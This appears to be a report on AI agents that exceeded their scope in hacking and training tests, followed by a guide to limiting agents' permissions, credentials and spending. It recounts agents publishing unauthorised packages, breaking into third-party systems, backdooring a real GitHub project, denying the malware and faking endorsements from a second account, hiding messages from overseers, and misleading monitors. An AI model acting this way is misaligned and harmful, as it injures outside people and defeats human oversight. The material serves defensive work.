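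Anthropic also tested a written reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 55% when there was one turn in between, and in 40% when there were three. Without a reminder it never stopped. These replays started in the middle of an attack, so a rule at the start of an ordinary task may work better. Still, the agent's run lasted more than 1,800 actions, and most of the drop in the reminder's effect came after a single turn.

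Anthropic attributes the agent's conclusions to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Tools for examining the model's internal activity gave hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic found the PyPI case only by reviewing its own test runs. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to review 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and it found three incidents across six runs.

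The PyPI case was one of six runs. In four others, agents running Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In the sixth, an internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule, so the model searched for alternatives and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

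Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Many of the runs may never have had an internet connection, or may have had tasks the agent could finish without one, so this rate does not measure the chance that an agent with internet access will misbehave. The count was also too low because Anthropic's search had missed a set of logs. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider scan of about 481 million logs found no other case as severe.

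In the fourth incident, the agent had accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information.

An explicit option to quit might have prevented this. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that it could abandon a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The same option could easily be given to an agent doing an ordinary job, such as setting up a website with a service that turns out to be unavailable.

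### Invented people on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. On 4 August it disclosed an incident in which its agents had internet access by design. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

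AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' misuse classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and actions in the versions sold to the public. It wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because until then it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction.

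One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review code, for words connected with the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a project's name happened to match, which led the agent to a second developer. Neither developer was connected to AISI. The agent decided to hide malicious code in software that one of them maintained, expecting an automatic update to carry it to a machine inside the exercise.

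The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted the code along with a genuine bug fix. When another user warned publicly that the submission contained malware, the agent denied it and altered its earlier work to remove the evidence. It then used a second account, posing as an ordinary user of the software, to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It replied from the first account, thanking the second for its independent verification. Simon Willison's blog post about the case, *Incident Report* (2026), quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay the endorsement by a few minutes so that it would look independent.

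The agent also wrote to both developers under invented names. The maintainer rejected the code after about a day and a half of this. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several instances, and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

An account in a false name can do more damage than a forgotten free account because it can mislead people. The maintainer had to decide whether to trust a stranger's code, and the agent created an account posing as another person to influence that decision. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service.

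The accounts also outlasted the task the agent had opened them for. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that agents in separate sessions shared credentials, and that one wrote rules to keep the others from using up a shared request limit. AISI had isolated the sessions, but the agents could all reach the same public website.

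Counting runs is a better way to compare the models than counting actions, because one agent produced most of Mythos 5's 17 actions. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the Mythos 5 actions must have come from the other nine. That is 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). These figures still need caution because, as The Hacker News points out, AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions, and agents that reused an earlier agent's accounts were not independent of it.

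In some runs, an error in the prompt made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks such tasks make models more likely to break the rules, but agents also exceeded their scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI has not settled what the main agent believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* cites a passage of the agent's reasoning in which it judged that the year was probably 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". Even so, it seems to have wrongly decided that the developers were part of the exercise, and the attack went ahead. The attack also went ahead in the PyPI case, where the model had called the whole internet a simulation.

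### Computing power and accounts without a hacking exercise

An agent can also acquire resources during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced an agent called ROME, reports that Alibaba's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the company's training servers. Alibaba's researchers traced the traffic to the agent, which had diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining without being asked to. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score.

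ROME diverted processors it had already been given for its training tasks, so a limit on how many it could rent would not have helped. Alibaba would have needed to control which programs ran on the machines, or which outside addresses they could contact. Unlike the DN42 agent's server bill, the loss may not show up clearly on an invoice, even though the work the processors were meant to do slows down.

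Asymmetric Security reported on 1 October that OpenAI agents gathering public data also set up temporary email inboxes and opened accounts with online services, according to The Indian Express (2026).

### Operational failure or misalignment

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Anthropic argued that the models had pursued no goal of their own, and that they had arguably been reasonable to treat what they found as part of the exercise, because it had told them they had no internet access and instructed them to capture a flag. But in the same post, Anthropic said that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its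 environment.

Anthropic has since revised the view it expressed in the July sentence. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By 9 September it was calling the models' actions misaligned and the incidents serious.

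AISI put more weight on the agents' behaviour from the start. In its reading, the agents were trying to complete the task, and their persistence led to deception. AISI also accepted part of the blame, citing factors that included the open connection, errors in some prompts and the lack of monitoring designed for the exercise.

Outside experts disagree about what matters most in these incidents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of agents going rogue obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, is more troubled that the agents repeatedly chose routes nobody had authorised. He notes that developers have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this and still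 haven't managed it. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Willison found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", given an open connection and no classifiers.

Mitchell and Willison are right that the testers created the opportunity, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a sealed network. But the opportunity alone does not explain why some models took it much more often than others.

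*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the GitHub run from a point before the attack. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The surroundings were the same, so most of the difference must lie in the models. However, Mythos 5 was continuing its own earlier work, while the other models were continuing work they had not done, which may have made it easier for them to stop.

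In the other study, AISI found that Mythos 5 continued the attack even after repeated statements that its targets were real people with no connection to the exercise. The model often acknowledged the risk of harm and proceeded anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the July account, which attributed the behaviour mainly to a false belief, and it differs from the PyPI replays, where one unambiguous line was enough to stop the original upload. The two experiments began from different logs and used different wording, and it isn't clear which of these explains the difference. It is safer for deployers to assume that a model may continue even after being told its targets are real.

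Anthropic's training records also suggest that the model itself was a cause. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first with exercises that set an impossible task and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained the second without these exercises and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers it a mistake to have left out the exercises. It later trained another version with more of them, which averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

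Users will often face the same trade-off. A model that rarely asks questions or gives up is pleasant to work with, but the same behaviour becomes a problem when a task requires something nobody has approved.

Some of this behaviour had already appeared in training. During a task that involved buying a ticket, Mythos 5 had no payment card of its own but could see a colleague's. It wrote in its reasoning that using the card might be financial misuse, then went ahead on the grounds that the environment was only a sandbox (an isolated space for testing), which was true. Anthropic found similar excuses for reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of the model's training episodes, and they became less common as training went on. Even at that low rate, such reasoning is dangerous in an agent that can't reliably tell a test from a real shop.

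On this evidence, I think both causes contributed to the PyPI and GitHub cases, and the model contributed more than Anthropic first said.

 

The early Opus 4.6 incident fits the operational explanation better, because the agent tried to stop and the harness prevented it from stopping. However, the agent could still have declined to break into anything.

### What the simulated rates imply for ordinary products

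According to Kumari, AISI has also seen models other than Mythos 5 launch unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install, as in the PyPI and GitHub cases.

In Anthropic's own simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software, in 82% of runs. The rate was lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. It was lower still for two older models, at 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22% for Opus 4.7.

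Anthropic's figures are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. An agent might behave better with real people, or it might wrongly conclude that they are fake too, as Mythos 5 did.

These rates apply to agents that were given a hacking task and ran without misuse classifiers. A shopping agent asked to buy eggs has no hacking task and does have classifiers, so the 31% and 82% figures don't show how likely it is to exceed its scope. Anthropic tested its classifiers on the logs of the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. The classifiers triggered almost immediately, probably because the instructions described an attack.

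That result is reassuring about hacking, but it provides little evidence about purchases and accounts. There is no obvious reason for a classifier designed to detect cyberattacks to flag an agent that opens a free email account while building a website.

A more direct control is to check each action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has an automatic mode in which a separate classifier does this. Anthropic estimates that the classifier would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI case and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a refusal. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code prompts the user for instructions, so someone would probably have noticed the PyPI attack.

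The model's reasoning can also mislead the software that checks it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on logs from the PyPI case after the event. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when Anthropic removed those claims. Software that checks purchases could be misled in the same way if it reads the agent's justification for an order.

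Anthropic also tested agents on tasks closer to ordinary work, in software engineering, data engineering and server administration. It designed the tasks so that the agent could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Some models therefore try this outside hacking exercises too, although most everyday tasks can be finished within the limits set for the agent.

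These tests can't show how often a product would fail with its safeguards on, and they don't show that such a product is safe. To measure the failure rate of its own agent, a company would have to test it with the safeguards customers will have, on the work they will give it, and include some tasks that the agent can't finish without an unauthorised account or payment.

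## Setting the accounts, credentials and names an agent may use

An owner can set most of an agent's scope with barriers that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as the requirement for administrator rights that stopped the agent in the university lab. To do this, the owner must decide before the task starts which accounts, credentials and names the agent can use.

Written instructions still help. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. But in Anthropic's later replays, the effect of a written reminder faded within a few turns. So the prompt should state the limits, and software should enforce them.

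### From the task to a list of permissions

The owner starts by listing every operation the task needs. Each entry names a tool, an operation and the permitted values, because software can't enforce an instruction as vague as "whatever the site needs". An entry might read "Publish files to the bakery's hosting project". "Manage the hosting account" would be too loose, because it could cover upgrading the plan.

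*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions before they run, provides a useful form for these entries. It describes an action by six fields: the tool, the operation, its parameters, the identity behind it, what has happened so far in the session, and the time. A rule can refer to any of the first five, and the harness should refuse any action that no rule covers.

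The first version of the list will be too short, so the agent will stop over something trivial, and the owner will be tempted to replace ten narrow entries with one broad one. It is better to find the missing entries through a trial run with a person watching.

The list also fails if the agent can edit it, or if the harness accepts a claim of permission from a file in the agent's workspace. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has 155 test cases in which planted material accompanies an innocent request. In 25 of them the danger is that the agent exceeds its authority, and six of those rely on faked approvals. An outdated note saying "the boss has agreed to this" could mislead an agent just as well as these attacks. The harness should read permissions from a place that the agent can't write to.

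### A separate identity and a short-lived credential

An agent that uses its owner's login can do everything the owner can, which is how Operator had access to Fowler's saved cards. The owner should instead create a separate user account for the agent, with only the permissions on the list.

Errico requires a compliant system to tie each action to the person the agent acts for, the service account, the particular agent and session, and the permissions each held at the time. If the system can't verify an identity, it must refuse or flag the action.

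If the agent has a separate identity, the owner can cut it off without locking out anybody else, and can tell its domains from those a colleague bought. A separate identity takes time to set up and may need another paid seat, and many consumer sites offer only one login per customer. It also achieves little if the owner gives the agent a broad role for convenience. Errico's example is a calendar tool that can also reach email and files because it has administrator rights over a company's entire Google Workspace.

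The agent's credential should work only for the listed operations and expire soon after the task, or even after a single operation. Errico suggests testing the restrictions by requesting a credential for reading and checking that it can't write. An owner can run the same test on any token before giving it to the agent.

However, Errico recommends narrow credentials but does not require them. A vendor may call a product AARM-compliant once it meets the specification's six mandatory requirements, even if the product runs on one powerful, long-lived key. A buyer should therefore ask about requirement R9, which covers least privilege.

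Short-lived credentials can interrupt long tasks, and the service that issues them becomes a target for thieves. They also don't limit how much an agent can obtain before they expire, as the DN42 server bill showed. Registering a domain takes seconds, so even a five-minute token would leave time to buy dozens.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

A model's context is the text it receives while it works, including its instructions and the results of its tool calls. If a password or key appears there, the model can copy it into a command, a public file or a message to another agent. To prevent this, the harness or a separate proxy can hold the key outside the context. The model writes a call that refers to "the hosting account", and the harness or proxy then adds the key.

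Freestone (2026), in *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*, recommends this design together with a policy check on every request for data. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data controls, but he acknowledges that the approach governs only access to data that a company has placed behind the control, and does not control how an agent behaves towards an outside host.

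Some tools don't fit the design. If a website accepts only a password typed into a browser, a person has to log in for the agent, which makes unattended work difficult.

An agent can misuse access without seeing the secret that grants it, as the egg purchase showed. Secrets can also reach the agent's context by other routes, such as a configuration file it opens while looking for something else. In one test incident that Freestone describes, a model found login details that had already been posted publicly. A proxy can't hide those, so the owner has to limit where the agent can go.

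### Why a list of destinations is not enough

An allowlist permits only the destinations or operations listed on it. The simplest kind lists hosts, and a network filter drops requests to any other host. An agent building a website might be able to reach the hosting company, the code repository and a package registry, but not a grocery shop or a free email provider. It also couldn't look up an error message on an unlisted site. For many tasks, losing that access reduces the agent's usefulness more than anything else in the procedure.

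A host that is safe to read from can be unsafe to write to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from the company's research systems. OpenAI had cut some agents off from the internet but let them install software from a package service that it hosted itself. The agents wrote files to the service and used it as a message board. The service also had its own internet connection for fetching packages, and the agents found a flaw that made it forward their requests to the internet.

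*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of allowed destinations would not have flagged the messages, because it would already include the repository. A rule that permitted only reading from the repository could have flagged them, provided the logs recorded the repository, the operation and the result.

Public package registries differ in how easily an owner can allow downloads while blocking uploads. PyPI takes uploads at a separate address, so an allowlist of exact hosts can leave that address out, but an entry for everything under pypi.org lets uploads through. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, uses one address for both.

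The rule therefore has to specify which operations are allowed. On the web, a program usually reads with a GET request and publishes with a PUT or POST request, so a filter can allow GET and refuse PUT and POST. The filter has to run where it can read the unencrypted request, because an ordinary firewall can read only the host of an encrypted one.

Even a rule about which operations an agent may perform can have gaps, because a request that appears only to read something can leave a trace that another agent finds. OpenAI gives an example, hypothetical but close to what it observed, in which agents hid messages in web addresses that a shared index page stored.

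A private mirror is safer for packages. It holds copies of packages that somebody has already fetched, on a server with no upload function and no outgoing connection. If a package is missing, the agent has to wait for a person to add it.

### Refusing new accounts

If an owner gives an agent no credential for publishing, the agent may still publish, because it could open its own account, as Mythos 5 did on PyPI. The agent should not open any account unless the task is to open one.

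No filter will recognise every sign-up form, so it is easier to withhold the information the forms require. Most services require a working email address and some require a phone number, which held up the PyPI agent. An agent with no inbox and no access to a free email provider would fail at most sign-up pages. But an agent that manages its owner's email can already confirm new accounts, so it is a poor candidate for open access to the web.

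Some interfaces create accounts as a side effect, as Cloudflare's protocol with Stripe does for new users. If the owner opens the account beforehand, they then have to grant the agent access, which adds a human step.

The drawback is that work stops whenever the agent needs a service the owner doesn't use yet, because a person has to sign up. That person also reads the terms, or at least knowingly accepts them. If the task is to open accounts, as when a company tests its own sign-up page, the list should name the service, the email address to use and the number of accounts.

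### Checking each tool call

A credential or a network filter can enforce some of these limits. Others, such as "one domain and no more", need a check on every tool call. In Errico's specification, the check works as follows:

1. The software intercepts the call before it reaches the tool and fills in the six fields.
2. It compares them with the rules, and a rule with higher priority wins.
3. It allows the call, refuses it, changes its parameters, holds it for a person, or defers it because the available information doesn't settle the matter. If a deferred call waits too long, the default is refusal.
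4. It writes a signed record of the call, the rule that applied, the decision and the outcome.

Errico separates hard prohibitions, which no justification can override, from rules that depend on the session. For most agents, opening accounts should be a hard prohibition. Whether an agent may register a domain may depend on the session, since the owner may have wanted the first registration but not authorised a second.

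Errico also recommends measuring how far an action has drifted from the original request. Software converts the request r and the action a into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then computes the distance between them, d = 1 − cos(r, a). A large distance should prompt a closer look.

This measure is probably weak for purchases. If the owner asked only for acmecorp.dev, also registering acmecorp.app would score as very close to the request, but a simple count of the names registered would catch the extra one.

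The check can run in several places, and each misses something. A gateway between the agent and its tools requires little change to the agent, but shell commands and direct web requests don't pass through it. A check inside the harness can cover those too, if developers connect every path to it. A monitor in the operating system is the hardest to avoid, but it records only that a program opened a connection or started another program, not that the purpose was to buy a domain. If an agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers, customers need the vendor to provide a check that finishes before the tool runs. Errico recommends combining several of these, but doesn't report testing the combination.

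Hua and colleagues provide some evidence of what can be detected with such rules. In their insurance scheme, the company that provides an agent promises that the agent will follow certain rules, and deposits money as a guarantee. The harness logs the agent's tool calls. A user who suspects a violation files a claim, and an independent verifier applies the rule to the log. If the agent broke the rule, the user is paid from the deposit. The scheme doesn't block any actions, but a check that runs before an action would need much the same information.

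The rules found at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any. That figure overstates how well they work for the purposes of this section, because 427 of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, where the rules caught 93%. In the other two benchmarks, which cover customer service and office tasks, they caught only 52 of 282, or 18%. When Hua and colleagues changed the harness to record information such as the user's consent as structured data, this rose to 167, or 59%. With that change, the rules raised a false alarm in about 7% of clean runs across all three benchmarks.

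The 18% and 59% figures are approximate because a majority vote of three language models determined which runs contained violations. The vote matched the judgement of two human annotators in 51 of 60 sampled runs.

If a rule checks the agent's actions against a list of permissions, the harness has to add any permission the owner grants in conversation to that list, or the rule will refuse something the owner asked for. In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the request. The rule flagged the email because her address was not in its list of recipients.

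Hua and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit, that their system can check only what a tool call records. A shell tool can run almost any command, and although a rule can require approval for the exact command, it can't establish what the command did. They cite a case in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's location wrong in a delete command and ran it on the user's home directory. The log would contain the command but not a list of the lost files. A command that runs a script called build.py could assemble a website or publish a package, and the log entry would look the same either way.

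An owner can move consequential operations, such as registering domains and publishing packages, out of the shell. The agent can then perform them only through dedicated tools, which record each operation and the domain or package name. The shell runs in a container, an isolated environment that holds no credentials for domain registrars or package registries and can't reach them. This is less convenient for developers, who are used to doing everything from the command line.

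### Names that nobody can claim

Names cause a separate problem, especially in tests. In one case, Anthropic's agents attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. According to Freestone, the testing company Irregular responded by rechecking its exercises for overlaps with real domains. He objects that a name is only a label and can't control access.

In the PyPI case, the missing package's name would have passed the check because no package had that name, which is also why the agent could publish one. Anyone, including the agent, can claim an unused name in a public registry, so testers need names that the agent can't claim.

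Internet standards provide some domain names that an agent may use. RFC 2606, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 1999, reserves four endings: .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost. No registrar can sell a name under them. The RFC also reserves example.com, example.net and example.org.

A fictional company's server can use a name ending in .test, which the tester's private name server directs to a machine inside the exercise. If a lookup for that name reaches the public internet, it returns no address. The .invalid ending suits an address that should never work, such as a fictional employee's old email address. It is a poor choice for a server because, under a later standard, RFC 6761, software that looks up names should report at once that a .invalid name doesn't exist. RFC 5737 sets aside three blocks of numerical addresses for examples.

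A capable model will recognise reserved domain endings and may conclude that it is in a test. A tester who wants a realistic exercise can buy ordinary domains instead. Nobody else can register them unless the tester's registration lapses, so the tester should turn on automatic renewal.

PyPI has no equivalent of .test, but the exercise can use a private registry that holds every package its documents mention and has no route to the public one. If the exercise needs the public registry, the tester can first publish a harmless package under each name, because only accounts with rights to a project can upload new versions of it. PyPI's policy treats empty packages as name squatting and allows their removal, so each placeholder should have some working function. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, and only its members can publish packages whose names begin with it.

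Placeholders protect only the names the tester has thought of. Before a run, someone should search the exercise's files for every outside name, including usernames and software projects as well as companies and packages. In AISI's exercise, the accidental match was with a software project. Owning the names doesn't make an open connection safe, because the agent can still attack something else.

### A permission table for a small website

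Suppose a bakery wants an agent to build a five-page website. The table gives a workable scope for when the bakery already has a domain and another for when the agent may register one.

| Item | Bakery already has a domain | Agent may register one domain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own user, with no administrator role | The same |
| Site files | Read and write in one repository | The same |
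| Hosting | Publish to one named project; no new projects or changes of plan | The same |
| DNS records | Change the existing domain's web records but not its mail records | Set the new domain's web records |
| Domain search and price check | No | Yes |
| Domain registration | No | One name from a list of three, for one year, with renewal off and the bakery's contact details |
| Software packages | Download from a private mirror; no publishing | The same |
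| New accounts | No | No; the owner opens the registrar account |
| Payment | None | The registrar account's payment method, within a spending limit |
| Shell | In a container with no credentials, able to reach only the mirror | The same |
| Expiry | End of the working day | The same, but the registration token expires after the order |

In the first version, the agent is limited mainly by its credentials. For example, if its GoDaddy token only allowed it to configure domains, the registrar itself would refuse an order.

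The second version is harder, because a token that permits registration generally covers any name the registrar sells. The harness has to enforce the name, the term and the number. In simplified form, its rules for the registrar tool could look like this:

```
rule: one_listed_domain                priority: 200
  operation = register
  name is in approved_names
  years = 1
  domains_registered_so_far = 0
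  decision: hold for the owner's approval

rule: look_but_do_not_buy              priority: 100
  operation = search or check_price
  decision: allow

rule: everything_else                  priority: 0
  decision: refuse
```

If the agent orders a listed name, the first rule holds the order until the owner accepts it. If the agent then tries to add the .app version, the order matches neither of the first two rules, so the last rule blocks it. If two orders are sent at the same moment, the count could still be zero when each is checked, so the harness should raise the count before it sends an order and lower it only if the registrar confirms that the order failed.

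An agent could also try to contact the registrar directly from the shell, where these rules don't apply. But it would find no token there, and the network filter would drop the request.

### Whether tight limits provoke workarounds

One objection to these limits is that an agent that meets a refusal may try another route, which may be worse. Errico includes this pattern in what he calls intent drift. In his illustration, an agent that has been refused searches for different credentials when it should report the problem to the user. He gives no data on this.

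The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's investigation, which found that the company's agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some took riskier steps as they spent more effort. Of the 898 tasks in the exercise, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's sandbox tests on ordinary technical work gave similar evidence for Mythos 5 but not for Mythos 5.1, so capable agents do not necessarily have this tendency.

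None of this evidence compares tight and loose limits on the same task, and no published study appears to have done so. OpenAI's evidence is about tasks that were too hard, not tasks with narrow permissions. Loosening the owner's limits would also leave some obstacles in place, such as the email provider's sign-up rules that led the PyPI agent to look for money.

A narrow scope blocks a task only if it leaves out something the task needs. If the bakery's site can't go live without a domain, the owner should either let the agent register one or ask only for a draft. The agent also needs a way to stop, such as the explicit option to quit that worked in Anthropic's replays. When the harness refuses an action, its message could include that option, the limit that applied and instructions for requesting more access.

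The objection is most convincing when the limits block one way of buying but not another. An owner might block the registrar's tool but leave the agent a browser logged in to the same registrar. The agent could then buy the domain through the website, and the log would show a series of clicks instead of an order with a domain name and a price. An owner who can't block the browser route may be better off allowing the purchase through the tool, where a rule can at least check the name.

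## Limiting what an agent can spend

A list of permissions specifies what an agent may buy, but repeated small purchases can cost more than a single large one. The owner therefore also needs a spending limit, and needs to know who will refuse a payment that exceeds it.

### A limit per purchase and a limit on the total

In an invented example, an agent may buy domains for up to $20 each. Because of a fault, the harness reports every successful order as an error, so the agent assumes the name is taken and tries another. It orders 200 domains at $12 each. Every order is below the $20 limit, so they all go through, and the owner pays $2,400.

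A daily limit of $60 stops the agent after five domains, because a sixth would bring the day's total to $72. But the limit resets each day, so if nobody notices the fault, the agent can buy five more the next day, and after 40 days it will have spent the same $2,400. The owner also needs a limit for the whole task. If the task is to buy one domain for at most $20, a $20 limit on the task ends the loop after the first purchase, since two domains would cost $24.

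The domains can also cost more later. If the first five renew at $40 each, they cost $200 a year, unless automatic renewal is off, which is the default at Cloudflare. A limit in the harness won't block these charges, because the registrar starts them without the agent. A limit on the card might block some of them. If all five renewals fell on one day, a $60 daily limit would allow one and block four. But it could just as easily block the renewal of a domain that the owner's business depends on.

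### Five ways to give an agent money

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to let it use a card the owner has already saved with a shop. This works almost everywhere, and it is how Operator paid for the eggs. The only cap is usually the card's credit limit, which the bank set for all of the owner's spending.

A virtual card is a separate card number that draws on the owner's account and can have its own restrictions. A single-use card stops working after one payment, while a merchant-locked card works at only one merchant. In the looping example, a single-use card would pay for one domain, but a card locked to the registrar would pay for all 200 unless it also had a total limit. A single-use card needs an amount limit as well, because one payment can be large. It may also fail on a legitimate order that the shop charges in two parts.

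These restrictions are strong because the agent doesn't enforce them. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of payments by agents, explains that the issuer of a restricted card token checks the merchant, the amount and the expiry date before any money moves. These checks don't cover what is bought, so an agent can still use a card locked to a registrar to buy the wrong domain name if the price is within the limit.

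A prepaid balance limits an agent to what the owner has deposited, as long as automatic top-ups are off and the provider doesn't let the balance go negative. When several agents share a balance, though, some can use up what the others need. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a team of agents that share a pool of service credits, topped up once a day. No agent has a reason to hold back, so together they empty the pool early and every task stalls, including those that used little. Separate balances prevent this but leave some money idle.

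A cryptographic wallet is a key that authorises transfers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Its balance also caps what an agent can spend, but no bank can refuse a payment. The trade publication ITWeb points out that nobody can switch off such a wallet at the protocol level. Some issuers of stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value such as one dollar, can freeze an address, but an owner is unlikely to arrange that in the few minutes a loop of payments takes, so keeping the balance small is safer.

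Keeping a wallet's balance small offers poor protection if the wallet has granted an allowance, which is permission for another account to withdraw from it. One common form of unlimited allowance has no expiry date and lets its holder withdraw repeatedly and send the money anywhere (You et al.). The holder can also withdraw money that the owner adds months later.

The fifth way is a payment mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy, from whom and up to what amount. It sets conditions on a card or wallet but holds no money itself. It limits spending only if the companies that handle the payment check those conditions.

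### How a signed mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement of the donation to 28 April 2026.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's means of payment. Each mandate has an open form, which sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed form, which authorises a specific purchase. Some descriptions, including the one by You and colleagues, list three mandates instead, called intent, cart and payment.

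AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of a pair of gold trainers. If the owner wants the agent to buy them unattended, the process is as follows:

1. The owner sets the task, and the agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate covers one pair of the trainers from one shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200, payable to that shop.
2. A screen that the protocol calls a trusted surface, which must not rely on a language model, shows the conditions to the owner. The owner confirms, for instance with a face scan, and the surface signs both mandates so that any later change is detectable. Each mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, which prevents another agent from using it. In the sample, the mandates expire after an hour.
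3. The owner leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates, in this case for $199, and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If the purchase meets the conditions, the provider issues a payment token for it.
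6. The shop compares the basket with the conditions in the checkout mandate and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
7. The processor and the shop return signed receipts.

Open mandates are unnecessary when the owner is present, because the owner sees the finished order on the trusted surface and approves the closed mandates directly. A shop that is unsure whether an order meets the owner's conditions can also require this approval by returning an error that brings the owner back.

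The documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to make the checks. This also protects against mistakes, because an agent that misreads "find the cheapest eggs" as an order to buy them would have no signed mandate to present.

This protection disappears if the agent can also pay with a saved card in a browser.

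### Where a mandate's limits can fail

The protocol also lets the company that provides the agent sign the mandate with its own key, instead of the owner signing, if the companies checking the mandate trust that provider. The sample mandates appear to work this way, since the label on their signing key refers to an agent provider. The merchant then relies on the provider's assurance that the owner agreed. This is better evidence than a consent record that any program can fill in, but it still depends on how the provider obtained the consent.

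The agent also drafts the conditions. If it writes "up to $200" when the owner had $100 in mind, the owner has to notice the difference on the screen. The signature will prove that the owner accepted $200, even if the owner barely read the conditions.

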